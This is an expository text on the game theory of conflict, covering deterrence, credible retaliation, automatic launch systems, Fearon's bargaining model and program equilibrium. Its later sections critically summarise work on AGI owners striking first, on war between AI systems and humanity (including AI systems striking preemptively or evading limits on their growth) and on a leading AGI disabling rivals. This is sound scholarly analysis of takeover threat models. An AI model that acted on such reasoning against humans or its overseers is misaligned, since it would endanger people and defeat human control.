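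If the losses from war are small and moving first is a large advantage, moves in this dispute are complements, meaning that each side is more inclined to move in when it expects the other to do so. Otherwise they are substitutes. When war would bring very heavy losses, a side that finds the other already in possession will usually concede, so each is tempted to move in if it expects the other to stay put. Heavier losses can even make war more likely, because a challenger can then demand more, which encourages both sides to challenge.

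The result assumes that the victim of a challenge can concede. Baliga and Sjöström note that if a surprise attack led automatically to war, the players' moves could again become strategic complements when war is very harmful and the first mover has a large advantage. This may apply to players who can eliminate each other, since a victim has little reason to concede if conceding means its own destruction.

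If fear makes a rival more likely to attack, a government should reassure it, because a visible build-up makes war more likely. If fear deters the rival, toughness may persuade it to stay out of a conflict. Third parties can also affect the outcome: extremists can start a war by spreading alarm when fear provokes attack, while pacifists can prevent one by persuading one side to back down when fear deters.

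A government may not know which kind of rival it faces. Baliga and Sjöström consider a small country that might be developing weapons of mass destruction and a major power that might attack it. A greedy power wants the country's resources and attacks if it thinks the country is probably unarmed, while a fearful power wants only safety and attacks if it thinks the country is probably armed.

Suppose the greedy power attacks if it thinks the chance that a country has weapons is below 30%, and the fearful power attacks if it thinks the chance is above 60%. A country that keeps the chance at 40% and refuses to show whether it has weapons is safe from both. If inspectors revealed the truth, the fearful power would attack if the country were armed, and the greedy power would attack if it were not.

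## Retaliation and whether the threat of it is credible

A second strike, meaning retaliation by a player that has already been attacked, can make peace an equilibrium even where attack would otherwise be dominant. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the running example, a lone attacker expects 0.64 and peace gives each player 0.50. Suppose retaliation follows an attack with probability r and leaves the attacker with nothing. A player who attacks a rival who holds then expects 0.64(1 − r). As with the risk of a shared catastrophe, this is better than peace only if r is below about 22%.

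Retaliation therefore doesn't have to be certain, or even likely, to deter an attack. An attacker sure to win the whole resource undamaged (W = 1) would still do better to hold if the chance of retaliation were above one half.

However, a threat of this kind can leave the mutual attack equilibrium in place. If retaliation is just as likely after a mutual attack, a player who expects an attack gets 0.40(1 − r) by attacking and 0.16 by holding, so attacking is better until r reaches 60%. Between 22% and 60% the players are in an assurance game, and peace is the sole equilibrium only above 60%.

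### Weapons that survive the first blow

A state can retaliate only with the forces that survive the attack. Schelling distinguishes a balance in which either side can destroy the other from one in which both can, no matter who strikes first. Gunfighters in the Old West were in the first kind of balance, since whoever drew faster usually lived. If each could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing first.

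If bombers are counted by how many would survive an attack, 200 that are safe are worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10% chance of surviving. Even an enemy's missile submarines are reassuring, because an enemy that trusts them has less reason to strike early. Accurate weapons aimed at the other side's missiles give their owner a reason to strike first, but weapons that can only hit cities do not. Schelling compares the result to the old practice of exchanging hostages, with each side holding the other's population.

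The same reasoning can count against disarmament. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter its rival, and each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the state has 200 missiles, the rival needs just over 200 to bring it below 100. If it has 400, the rival needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. So cheating on an arms limit is more tempting when the limit is low. Schelling calls this a greatly simplified picture and doesn't offer it as a general argument for arms races.

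### Threats that nobody would carry out

Surviving weapons are of no use as a deterrent if the attacker expects their owner not to fire them. Suppose that A moves first and that B, if A attacks, decides whether to retaliate. Retaliating leaves A with nothing but also destroys part of what B could still hope to keep. The game can end in three ways, with A's payoff first:

- A holds: 0.50, 0.50.
- A attacks and B does not retaliate: 0.64, 0.16.
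- A attacks and B retaliates: 0, 0.10.

One Nash equilibrium is for A to hold and B to plan to retaliate if attacked. A would get nothing by attacking, and B loses nothing by having a plan that it never has to carry out. But B's threat is not credible, because if A did attack, B would get 0.10 by retaliating and 0.16 by not retaliating. A second equilibrium, in which A attacks and B does not retaliate, does not depend on a threat that lacks credibility.

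Reinhard Selten's concept of subgame perfection separates the two. A subgame starts at a point where the player to move knows everything that has happened so far, and it includes everything that can follow. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The analysis here starts with B's decision. B will not retaliate, so A attacks, and this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Mäler explained in *Award ceremony speech*, when Selten received the Nobel prize in economics, that the concept excludes equilibria that rest on empty threats or promises.

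Selten first called subgame perfect equilibria "perfect". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, he renamed them and used "perfect" for equilibria that pass the stricter trembling-hand test. He also pointed out that a table of strategies and payoffs isn't enough to determine whether an equilibrium is subgame perfect, because it leaves out the order of moves.

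The result depends on retaliation leaving B worse off. If A's attack had left B with nothing to lose, B would be indifferent between retaliating and not, and the peaceful equilibrium would also be subgame perfect. So the threat is least credible when the victim still has something to lose, and after total destruction a very small motive would be enough to decide whether the victim retaliates.

Zagare (2023), in *Double deterrence*, complains that Cold War theorists solved the problem of making retaliation credible by assuming that players are rational when someone deters them and irrational when they deter others. He quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1959 that the enemy must expect us to be "vindictive and irrational if he attacks us." In the alternative theory in *Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2000), players are always rational, and a threat is credible only if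 carrying it out would be rational.

### Automatic retaliation

B could hand the decision to retaliate over to a machine before A moves. If A knows that the machine will retaliate if attacked, A expects 0.50 from holding and nothing from attacking, so A holds. This works only if A can see the machine and B can't switch it off, because B would want to switch it off once A had attacked.

The Soviet Union built a system close to automatic retaliation, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it used radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had also lost contact with the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. The officer still had to decide whether to launch, so the doubt about whether anyone would retaliate applied to the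 officer instead of the leaders.

Schwartz and Horowitz also tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. They asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO not to help. Explicit nuclear threats were more credible than vague ones. There was some evidence in all three groups that automating the threat strengthened it further, though the pattern was inconsistent. In this scenario Russia uses the threat to protect a conquest, so the result is only indirect evidence about retaliation for an attack on one's own country.

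The obvious objection to automatic retaliation is that a false alarm could trigger it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on. A fully automatic system would have had no officer to make that judgment. An enemy or a third party might also hack the system. In one scenario of a series of war games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, between 11% and 21% of the groups that could exploit a weakness in the other side's nuclear command launched a nuclear attack.

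A state might accept a lot of this risk. In the running example, B would gain even from a machine with a 50% chance of destroying both sides by accident, because half of 0.50 is 0.25, which is more than the 0.16 that B gets if A attacks. A would bear the same risk without gaining anything.

### Revenge and reputation

Payoffs include everything a player cares about, so retaliating is rational for a leader who wants revenge badly enough. In the game above, revenge only has to be worth more than 0.06 to B for the threat to be credible. Peace is then the only subgame-perfect outcome.

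*'Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It'* (2017) argues that nuclear deterrence relies in practice on the desire for revenge. People take pleasure in revenge for its own sake, and the taste for it evolved because it discouraged attacks. Deterrence is stronger because avengers do not stop to weigh the consequences. The desire for revenge would also explain why states station small groups of advisers on an ally's territory. Such a group could not stop an invasion, but its death would give the protecting state a motive for revenge that the loss of the ally's land might not.

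The argument draws on studies of chimpanzees and bonobos and on ordinary human quarrels, but no leader of a nuclear state has yet had to respond to a nuclear attack. The article concedes that others can't always know in advance whether a policymaker is truly vengeful. Every leader would like to seem vengeful, so a leader's claim to be vengeful is weak evidence. Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think he was capable of anything, and that does not appear to have worked.

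Even so, A has to be fairly confident that its victim is not vengeful. If half of all leaders would retaliate and their weapons survive an attack half the time, the chance of retaliation is 25%, just enough to deter A. If the weapons survive only 40% of the time, the chance falls to 20% and A attacks.

If B has several enemies, it might also accept a loss from retaliating against A to discourage the others. But a reputation for retaliating is useful only if B survives A's attack. In the running example, B has a one-in-five chance of surviving, so the reputation must be worth more than 0.30 to a surviving B to outweigh the 0.06 that B loses by retaliating. That threshold is more than half of B's peacetime payoff.

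Reputation has another weakness, which Selten called the chain store paradox, after a retailer that must decide whether to fight a new competitor in one town after another. In the last town the retailer has no future competitors to deter, so it gives in. Fighting in the second-to-last town therefore deters nobody, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town, as it does for trading partners who know which exchange will be their last. Doubt about the retailer's preferences can block this reasoning, because competitors may then take a fight as a sign that it likes fighting.

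Leaders can also stake their standing at home on carrying out a threat. Schwartz and Horowitz cite evidence that voters punish a leader who fails to carry out an explicit nuclear threat, but not one who backs away from a vague one. The risk of punishment may make a threat to protect an ally more credible, but it adds little to a threat to avenge the voters themselves.

### Threats that leave something to chance

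A state normally has to threaten that it will act. If it says only that it may, it admits that it still has a choice, and the rival can guess what it will choose. Schelling saw an exception in threats whose outcome the threatener does not fully control. When a crisis puts both sides' forces on alert, a false alarm or a misreading could start a war that neither government wanted. A rival who provokes the crisis has to accept that risk, even if it doubts that the other side would deliberately choose mutual destruction.

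On this view, American troops in Europe were a series of tripwires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of general war would rise as an invader moved from one to the next.

A small risk of war can be enough to deter a small seizure. Suppose A holds 0.50 and could seize another 0.02 from B, at a 5% risk of a war that leaves both with nothing. Seizing it would give A an expected 0.494, so A does better to hold. If the threat fails, because A misjudged B or can't control its own allies, both sides still have a 95% chance of avoiding war.

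But B runs the same risk. After losing 0.02 it has 0.48, and a 5% chance of losing that is an expected loss of 0.024, more than A took. B would do better to accept the first loss unless it expects A to retreat. Schelling answers that much of the danger comes from precautions a state in a crisis would take anyway, so B doesn't have to choose it. But either side can exploit this danger, and the contest then resembles chicken. The risk also accumulates to a 40% chance of at least one catastrophe over ten crises with a 5% risk each.

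A chance of retaliation is a better deterrent against an attempt to eliminate B outright. A would have to be at least 78% sure that nobody on B's side would fire back, including commanders acting on their own. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated authority to launch in various circumstances, according to Schwartz and Horowitz. Delegation makes it harder for an attacker to be that confident, but it also lets more people start a war by mistake.

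### Repeated play when nobody can be eliminated

The threat of future conflict does not have the same credibility problem if both players are still there to carry it out. Suppose they play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with a new resource each round, and war never eliminates either of them. Each holds until one attacks, and from then on both attack in every round. As before, a payoff in the next round is worth γ times as much as the same payoff today.

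Holding for ever is worth P/(1 − γ). Breaking the peace brings W once and M in every later round, so holding is at least as good if

P/(1 − γ) ≥ W + γM/(1 − γ).

Multiplying by 1 − γ and rearranging gives

γ ≥ (W − P)/(W − M) = 0.14/0.24 ≈ 0.58.

Peace is therefore an equilibrium if the players value the next round at least 58% as much as the current one. It is also subgame perfect, because once fighting has begun, attacking is each player's best response to the other's attacks. This makes the threat of retaliation credible.

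Now suppose that the loser of an attack never plays again, and the winner keeps whatever survives in every later round. A lone attacker then expects an average of 0.64 per round for ever, compared with 0.50 in peace. A higher discount factor raises the total value of both in the same proportion, so attacking is better at any discount factor. As in the survival duel, retaliation can deter an attack only if the first strike may fail.

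Most attacks lie somewhere between these cases. If an attack settles the matter with probability k and otherwise leads to permanent conflict, the condition for peace becomes

γ(1 − k) ≥ 0.58.

A chance of elimination has the same effect as impatience. With γ = 0.9, peace can last if the attack would be decisive no more than 35% of the time. Above 42%, this threat can't keep the peace even between players who care about the distant future as much as the present.

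Patience can make war more attractive if the winner can repair the damage. In the assurance version of the running example, war destroys half of the resource and a lone attacker expects only 0.40. If the resource is whole again from the second round on, the attacker expects 0.80 in each later round. Attacking then beats peace whenever γ is above 0.25, although it would be a mistake in a one-round game.

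McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, reach a similar conclusion in a model where rivals must also pay for arms in every round of peace. A winner who has eliminated its rival no longer needs arms, so a patient player gains more by fighting. In their laboratory experiment, people chose conflict more often when the game was likely to continue. McBride and Skaperdas note that in ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemmas, a longer expected future makes people cooperate more. *The Costs of Conflict* shows, however, that cooperation becomes more likely if larger arsenals also make war more destructive.

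### Could an AI system escape retaliation?

The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* applies this kind of reasoning to a world in which many people control AGI systems that follow their orders. Any of them could tell a system to hide, build automated factories underground or in space, improve its own intelligence and invent new weapons. The post concludes that the first to attack would probably win, so the players face a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. It acknowledges that nuclear deterrence has worked so far, but with only nine participants.

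An attacker loses less to retaliation if it can hide some of its winnings. If it can put a share h of them out of reach, an attack is worthwhile when r(1 − h) is below 22%, so even certain retaliation fails to deter an attacker that can shelter more than 78% of its winnings. Whether an attacker could do this depends on what it values. An underground factory can protect machines, but a government that cares about its cities can't easily move them out of range. The post's author expects the worst actors to be the least restrained by such losses and so the most likely to strike first.

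However, a rival that can hide its factories can also hide a retaliatory force, much as countries hide missiles in submarines, so the attacker can't be sure of having found everything. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports an experiment in which pairs of players could buy "rockets" and strike each other, but a player who struck with fewer rockets than the rival destroyed only themselves. Strikes were much rarer when neither player could see how many rockets the other had. Striking brought no material gain, so the experiment does not show what people would do if the winner took everything.

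The premise about new weapons requires that a quickly invented weapon work the first time against defences designed by other AI systems, and that it disable nearly all means of retaliation at once. One commenter on the post doubted that attackers have such an advantage in most fields, and thought biotechnology came closest. A more modest development could weaken deterrence between today's nuclear powers. Schwartz and Horowitz mention work on whether AI could help track nuclear-armed submarines. Tracking them would lower r without a new weapon.

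The growing number of players matters less than the post suggests. If all players have equal shares and an attack on everyone else is worth 0.64, a single rival can deter the attack with about a 22% chance of being able and willing to retaliate. With eight rivals and the same value for an attack, each player has only a ninth of the resource to lose, so the overall chance of retaliation must be at least 83%. But any of the eight could retaliate, so if their chances are independent, each needs about a 20% chance. Deterrence would be much weaker if a weapon could defeat all of them in the same way, because their chances would no longer be independent.

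Another commenter saw a conflict between the post's claims that it would be hard to stop others from building AGI and that the first attacker would win. An attacker who could not stop new rivals from appearing would not have won for long. The author replied that stopping rivals could be possible but bloody, so scrupulous people would put it off and ruthless ones would not. After the discussion, the author expected the first groups with AGI to try to block the others early, even at some risk, and thought a handful of systems under a few governments could coexist for a time, though not indefinitely.

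## Why players fight when a settlement would be better for both

In the games so far, a player who holds keeps what it has. Rivals can also bargain, and because war destroys value, some peaceful division should leave both better off than fighting. For Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the central puzzle about war is why the two sides don't agree on such a division when both know in advance that fighting will be destructive.

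Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take a prize worth 1, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A then expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3. A settlement that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize leaves B with more than 0.3, so both prefer it to war. In general, the bargaining range for A's share runs from p − c₁ to p + c₂, where p is A's chance of winning and c₁ and c₂ are the amounts by which war reduces A's and B's payoffs. The width of this range is c₁ + c₂, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

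Fearon's result rests on three assumptions. There is one true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side likes gambling for its own sake. And the sides can divide the stakes finely enough to reach a settlement within the range.

This argument weakens a common explanation of war, that a state attacks because it expects to gain more than it loses. The attacker in the prisoner's dilemma expects to do better by attacking than by keeping its present half, but it should be just as happy with a larger share and no war. To explain the war, we therefore need to know why the players can't find such a division or can't trust each other to respect it. Because nobody enforces the settlement, it lasts only if peace is a Nash equilibrium at the new division.

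### Private information and bluffing

Two sides that are both optimistic about winning may find no division acceptable. If the prize is worth 1 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, each side demands at least its estimated chance of winning minus 0.1. When A puts its chance at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A demands at least 0.5 and B at least 0.6, which add up to more than the prize. The same happens whenever the two estimates add up to more than 1.2.

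Fearon points out that rational players with the same information should reach the same estimate of each side's chances of winning. If they disagree, they must have different information, and they could remove the disagreement by sharing it. Ignorance can therefore explain a war only if something also keeps the players from telling each other the truth.

Players fight partly because each wants a good deal as well as peace. Suppose A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand and doesn't know whether war would reduce B's payoff by 0.1 or 0.3. A tough B, which would lose 0.1, will accept a demand of up to 0.7, while a weak B will accept up to 0.9. If A's expected payoff from war is 0.5 and A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is weak, demanding 0.9 gives A an expected 0.74, compared with a certain 0.7 from demanding 0.7. A therefore makes the larger demand and accepts a 40% risk of war.

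B can't prevent this just by announcing that it is tough, because a weak B would say the same. To be convincing, B has to do something a weak state would be afraid to do, such as mobilising troops, which can make war more likely.

Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador on 21 July that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. The German chancellor hid how strongly he backed Austria because he did not want Germany to look like the aggressor. As a result, the British may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until late in the crisis.

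Sometimes a state would weaken its position by revealing its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply told them this, and explaining the war plan would have made it less likely to work.

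This mechanism makes war possible but doesn't determine when it will happen. *War Is in the Error Term* objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Likewise, in the example above, A has the same reasons to demand 0.9 whether B is weak or tough, but war happens only if B is tough.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) also objects that many wars continue, or even begin, after the uncertainty has gone. Of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually understood each other's strength and resolve. In the 1930s, Britain made larger and larger concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted. It went to war once it was confident that no concession it could accept would satisfy him.

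Powell concedes that Hitler might not have attacked Poland in 1939 if he had been certain that Britain would fight. But in the summer of 1940 he attacked Britain because it was standing firm, not because he doubted that it would. If both sides would fight even with full information, something other than uncertainty must be the cause.

### When striking first pays too well

A first-strike advantage can remove every stable settlement. In the running example, a lone attacker wins with probability 0.8. If war destroys a fifth of the resource, each side expects 0.64 from attacking a rival who does not attack, so each demands at least 0.64 to settle. Those demands total 1.28, more than the whole resource, which is worth 1. If war destroys half, each side demands only 0.4, and any division that gives each side between 0.4 and 0.6 is stable.

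The change comes at d = 0.375, where the game also turns from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. So bargaining can't get two equal players out of this prisoner's dilemma, because giving more to one increases the other's incentive to attack.

Dividing the resource unequally can help unequal players avoid war. In an earlier example, war destroyed 30% of the resource, and attacking alone was worth 0.56 to A and 0.42 to B. A attacked because its share in peace was only 0.5. If B raises A's share to 0.57 and keeps 0.43, neither gains by attacking alone, so peace becomes an equilibrium.

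Even when no division is stable, both players would prefer some divisions to war. Each demands 0.64 because of the advantage of striking first, but only one of them can have that advantage. An even split would give each player 0.50, compared with 0.40 from mutual war. Both would accept the split, but neither can trust the other to keep it, which is known as a commitment problem.

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of moving first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks it more likely that such an advantage narrows the bargaining range, which makes bluffing more dangerous. New weapons may widen the range if they make total victory and total defeat more likely without favouring whoever moves first. Players who care most about survival will then find war less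 attractive.

He also thinks two states should easily solve an assurance game by talking. That seems too optimistic, since mutual promises to cooperate often failed in the experiment by Clark and colleagues.

### When one side is losing power

A settlement can also fail because the balance of power is about to change. Suppose two sides compete over a resource worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period decides who gets both resources and destroys a fifth of their value, which leaves 1.6 for the winner. One side has a 0.9 chance of winning a war now but only a 0.1 chance in the second period.

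If the declining side fights now, it expects 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.44. If it waits, it gets at most the whole resource, worth 1, in the first period. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes the demands, so in the second period it leaves its rival only what the rival could get by fighting, here 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Waiting therefore yields at most 1.08, so the declining side attacks.

Powell allows the rising side to be more generous, since it can credibly promise anything that leaves it with at least what it could win by force. In the second period it could win 0.72 by force, so it can leave its rival up to 0.28. The table gives both figures and shows what happens if the chance of winning falls only from 0.7 to 0.3.

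| Declining side's chance of winning | Fighting now | Waiting, Fearon's model | Waiting, Powell's limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 0.9 to 0.1 | 1.44 | 1.08 | 1.28 | War |
| Falls from 0.7 to 0.3 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.44 | Peace |

In the first case, one deal would leave both sides better off than a war now, which gives the declining side 1.44 and the rising side 0.16. Under that deal, the declining side would get all of the first resource and 0.6 of the second, for a total of 1.6, and the rising side would get 0.4. But once the rising side is strong, it can get 0.72 by fighting, so it will not settle for 0.4. The declining side foresees this and attacks before the rising side becomes strong.

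Nobody in this example is mistaken, and nobody has to be greedy or hostile by nature. Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept after its rival had grown stronger, not because it expects an invasion later. Experimenters have since tested this prediction on people.

Powell gives a general condition for this kind of war. The rising side could secure more by fighting next period than by fighting now, and if that increase is larger than the value that peace would save, the players can't avoid war. In the first case the increase is 0.56 and peace would save 0.40, while in the second the increase is only 0.08.

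The peace in the second case depends on the game having just two periods, which makes the first period's concessions worth half of the total. If there is no last period and each period is worth 90% as much as the one before (γ = 0.9), the first period is worth only a tenth of the total, and a sudden fall from 0.7 to 0.3 also leads to war.

The speed of a side's decline matters as much as its size. With γ = 0.9 and the rising side making the demands, a side with a 0.9 chance of winning will wait if that chance falls by 3 percentage points per period, but will attack if it falls by 4. The rising side can concede enough in each period to make up for a slow decline, but not for a fast one.

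The rising side may therefore gain by limiting its own growth. Fearon interprets the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as an example of this. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power, as the Golan Heights were in 1967. A player might refuse even a small concession, because it would make the next demand harder to resist. Later work by Fearon, which Powell extends, shows that the players can avoid war by conceding in small steps if each step shifts power only slightly. War becomes possible when a small concession, such as a mountain pass, causes a jump in the recipient's chance of winning.

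Peace can also fail without any shift in power if deterrence costs too much. Suppose two very patient players share an income of 1 per period, and each must spend 0.15 per period on arms to deter the other. Peace leaves them 0.70 between them. A war that destroys a fifth of the income leaves 0.80 per period for the winner, who no longer needs arms, so at least one player expects more from war than from peace. President Eisenhower wrote in 1953 that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Mutual disarmament would be better for both players, but each would have to trust the other not to rearm.

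### Stakes that players can't divide

Some prizes can't be divided, such as a throne that two princes both claim. If the only possible outcomes are all or nothing, none of them may fall within the bargaining range. Fearon accepts this as a logical possibility but thinks it seldom explains a war, because states can add money or other issues to the deal, take turns, or draw lots. When they don't, the reason is often domestic politics rather than the nature of the prize.

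Powell argues that indivisible stakes are really another commitment problem. War already works like a lottery, but with losses for both sides. If A would win with probability 0.6 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, war gives A an expected payoff of 0.5 and B 0.3. Drawing lots with the same odds would give them 0.6 and 0.4, so both should prefer it. But the loser can then refuse to accept the result and fight.

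That difficulty is greatest when the stake is survival. A player who loses a lottery over survival gets nothing by accepting elimination, but in the running example with d = 0.2 it gets at least 0.16 by resisting, even if the other side strikes first. Such a lottery would therefore work only if someone could enforce the result. Money could not compensate the loser either, because an eliminated player can't use it.

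Survival is indivisible only if one player's survival requires the other's destruction. Two players who both want to live can usually both do so, but they have to settle how to share resources and who will be able to threaten whom. A player may still reject a generous share if the deal would leave it defenceless, because its rival cannot commit to not taking everything back later.

### Could AI and humanity reach a settlement?

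Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, have goals that conflict with human goals, and can reason strategically. Goldstein argues that war between such systems and humans is relatively likely, and gives three reasons.

The first reason is that the players may disagree about who would win. AI capabilities are hard to measure, the two sides have never fought, and they may analyse evidence in different ways. People may also assume that AI systems will always obey, and so feel certain of victory. Suppose the sides are dividing a prize worth 1, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. A side that is certain of winning will demand at least 0.9, and the other side will prefer to fight if it puts its own chance of winning above 0.2.

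However, two sides can be uncertain about who would win without disagreeing about the odds. If humans and AI systems both put the odds at even, the whole range from 0.4 to 0.6 would remain open. Goldstein recognises this, so the argument depends on the claim that the two sides would reason differently or that humans would be overconfident. Both claims are plausible, but they are forecasts about a situation that has never occurred.

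Goldstein's second reason is that AI systems are likely to grow stronger, perhaps suddenly, as developers use more computing power and AI systems improve other AI systems. Humans would then be the declining side, with a motive to attack early, and AI systems might anticipate this and strike first. Some possible compromises would also shift power, such as a right for AI systems to improve themselves, which would strengthen them, or an off switch, which would weaken them.

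Because players can bargain over gradual shifts in power, this argument depends mainly on sudden ones. Goldstein's evidence for sudden jumps comes partly from test scores, but he also says there is no obvious way to convert them into a chance of winning a war. A model that abruptly learns to solve a new kind of problem may add almost nothing to that chance, or a great deal. For the argument to hold, humans would also have to see the shift coming while they still had a good chance of winning.

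The third reason concerns how far a war would go once it had begun. States have sometimes limited their wars by respecting focal points such as coastlines, or the line between soldiers and civilians. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as an assurance game:

| | Other wages total war | Other wages limited war |
|---|---|---|
| Player wages total war | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Player wages limited war | 0 | 0.4 |

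With these payoffs, a player should choose total war if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to choose it too. Limits on war work best if both sides have similar things to protect. AI systems may have no cities or civilians, so humans would have nothing equivalent to spare in exchange for AI systems sparing theirs.

Goldstein proposes better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on their growth, more trade, and political rights for AI systems. AI systems might even get their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. These proposals partly conflict. A separate state would supply focal points, but it would also help AI systems act together. Goldstein elsewhere suggests preventing this by giving AI systems a strong national identity within human states. Limits on growth would need enforcement, and AI systems would have a reason to evade them.

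The analysis excludes AI systems that are vastly stronger than humans, because a very strong player hardly needs to bargain. When AI systems gain power faster, the motive for preventive war is stronger, but the two sides are evenly enough matched for the model to be useful for a shorter time.

### Conflict between AI systems

AI systems might also fight one another. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a sequence from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) set out several conditions that technical work on such conflicts must meet to be effective. They have in mind disasters such as a "flash war" in a world with several AGI systems. They ask what work on conflict would add to general work on making AI systems capable and aligned with human goals.

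The bargaining model suggests that greater capability would not be enough to prevent fighting. More capable systems might estimate each side's odds in a war more accurately, but they would still have a reason to bluff. In the two-period example, the players fight even though they understand everything about the game. They would need some way to commit themselves to a settlement, which programs that the other side can read might offer.

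The sequence assumes, without arguing for it, that the expected losses from such conflicts are large enough to deserve attention. It also leaves out governance, although an outside authority that could enforce agreements would solve the commitment problems described above.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider whether the first powerful AGI would permanently disable its rivals. In the simplest version of their model, a leader prepares an attack and a laggard, which starts later, prepares a defence. The attack succeeds if

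attack time < defence time + lag.

If an attack takes 100 days to prepare, a defence takes 50, and the laggard starts 51 days after the leader, the leader wins because its attack is ready one day before the defence. If scarce resources make both preparations take 50% longer, the attack is ready on day 150 and the defence on day 126, so the laggard survives even though it still starts 51 days late.

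In a fuller version, the leader weighs the chance of success against the cost of failure. Suppose it values victory at 1, leaving the laggard alone at 0.5 and a failed attack at 0.4. It should attack if its chance of success is above one in six. If a failed attack is worth nothing, the chance must be above one half. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that a leader will usually attack unless the penalty for failure is substantial. Defence becomes more attractive if there are more rivals, or if no system knows whether it is ahead.

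The model assumes that the systems will not bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that both of Fearon's obstacles to a settlement would be present, since the systems would have private information and a reason to lie about it, and could not trust each other's promises. But these obstacles don't always lead to war. When one side's chance of winning fell from 0.7 to 0.3 over two periods, peace held even though the rising side could not commit to keeping its promises.

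They also argue that the laggard has no reason to make concessions, since the leader would still gain by attacking afterwards. This is true only if the attack is worth more to the leader than continued concessions. If war would destroy a fifth of the resource, even a leader certain of victory would do better to accept a little over 80% in every period, and the laggard might prefer the remainder to extinction. If an attack would destroy almost nothing, however, the laggard would have to concede almost everything to prevent it. The case against bargaining therefore depends heavily on how much of the resource an attack would destroy.

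Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that trade might give the leader a reason to keep an agreement. They add that a system designed to tell the truth and honour its bargains would not be maximising expected utility. But if payoffs include everything a player cares about, such a system could still be maximising expected utility, because it can care about keeping its word. They don't recommend the model for conflict between AI and humans, which they expect to look more like a conventional war than a contest between computer attacks and defences.

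## Players who can predict or read each other's decisions

To test for a Nash equilibrium, we change one player's strategy and keep everyone else's fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma version of the running example, this means comparing the 0.50 that a player gets from peace with the 0.64 it would get by attacking while the other still held. But if the other player can read the first player's plans, it will see the attack coming and attack too. If the players are exact copies in the same situation, they make the same choice, so neither can attack alone. In both cases, the alternative to the 0.50 from peace is the 0.40 from mutual attack.

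A player whose rival reads its plans can change what the rival does by changing those plans, but a player can't causally affect a copy of itself that is deciding in another room.

### Programs that read each other

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs instead of moves. Suppose both players submit a "matching program", which holds if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise.

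The two programs have the same text, so both hold and each player gets 0.50. A player who submits anything else is attacked and gets at most 0.40. Neither player gains by switching alone, so mutual peace is an equilibrium, even though attack is dominant in the underlying game. The table compares the matching program with two simpler ones.

| | Other submits matching program | Other always attacks | Other always holds |
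|---|---|---|---|
| Player submits matching program | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Player always attacks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Player always holds | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because no program does better than 0.40 against one that always attacks. But among these three programs, the matching program weakly dominates constant attack, whereas in the survival duel weak dominance favoured shooting. Even a small chance that the other player has submitted the matching program is therefore a reason to submit it too.

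The matching program reads a hostile program before anyone moves, so its response, unlike a second strike, doesn't depend on surviving the first blow. The players also avoid the commitment problem that prevents some settlements, because nobody can change a program after submitting it. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* compares these programs to other conditional commitments, such as a shop's promise to match competitors' prices.

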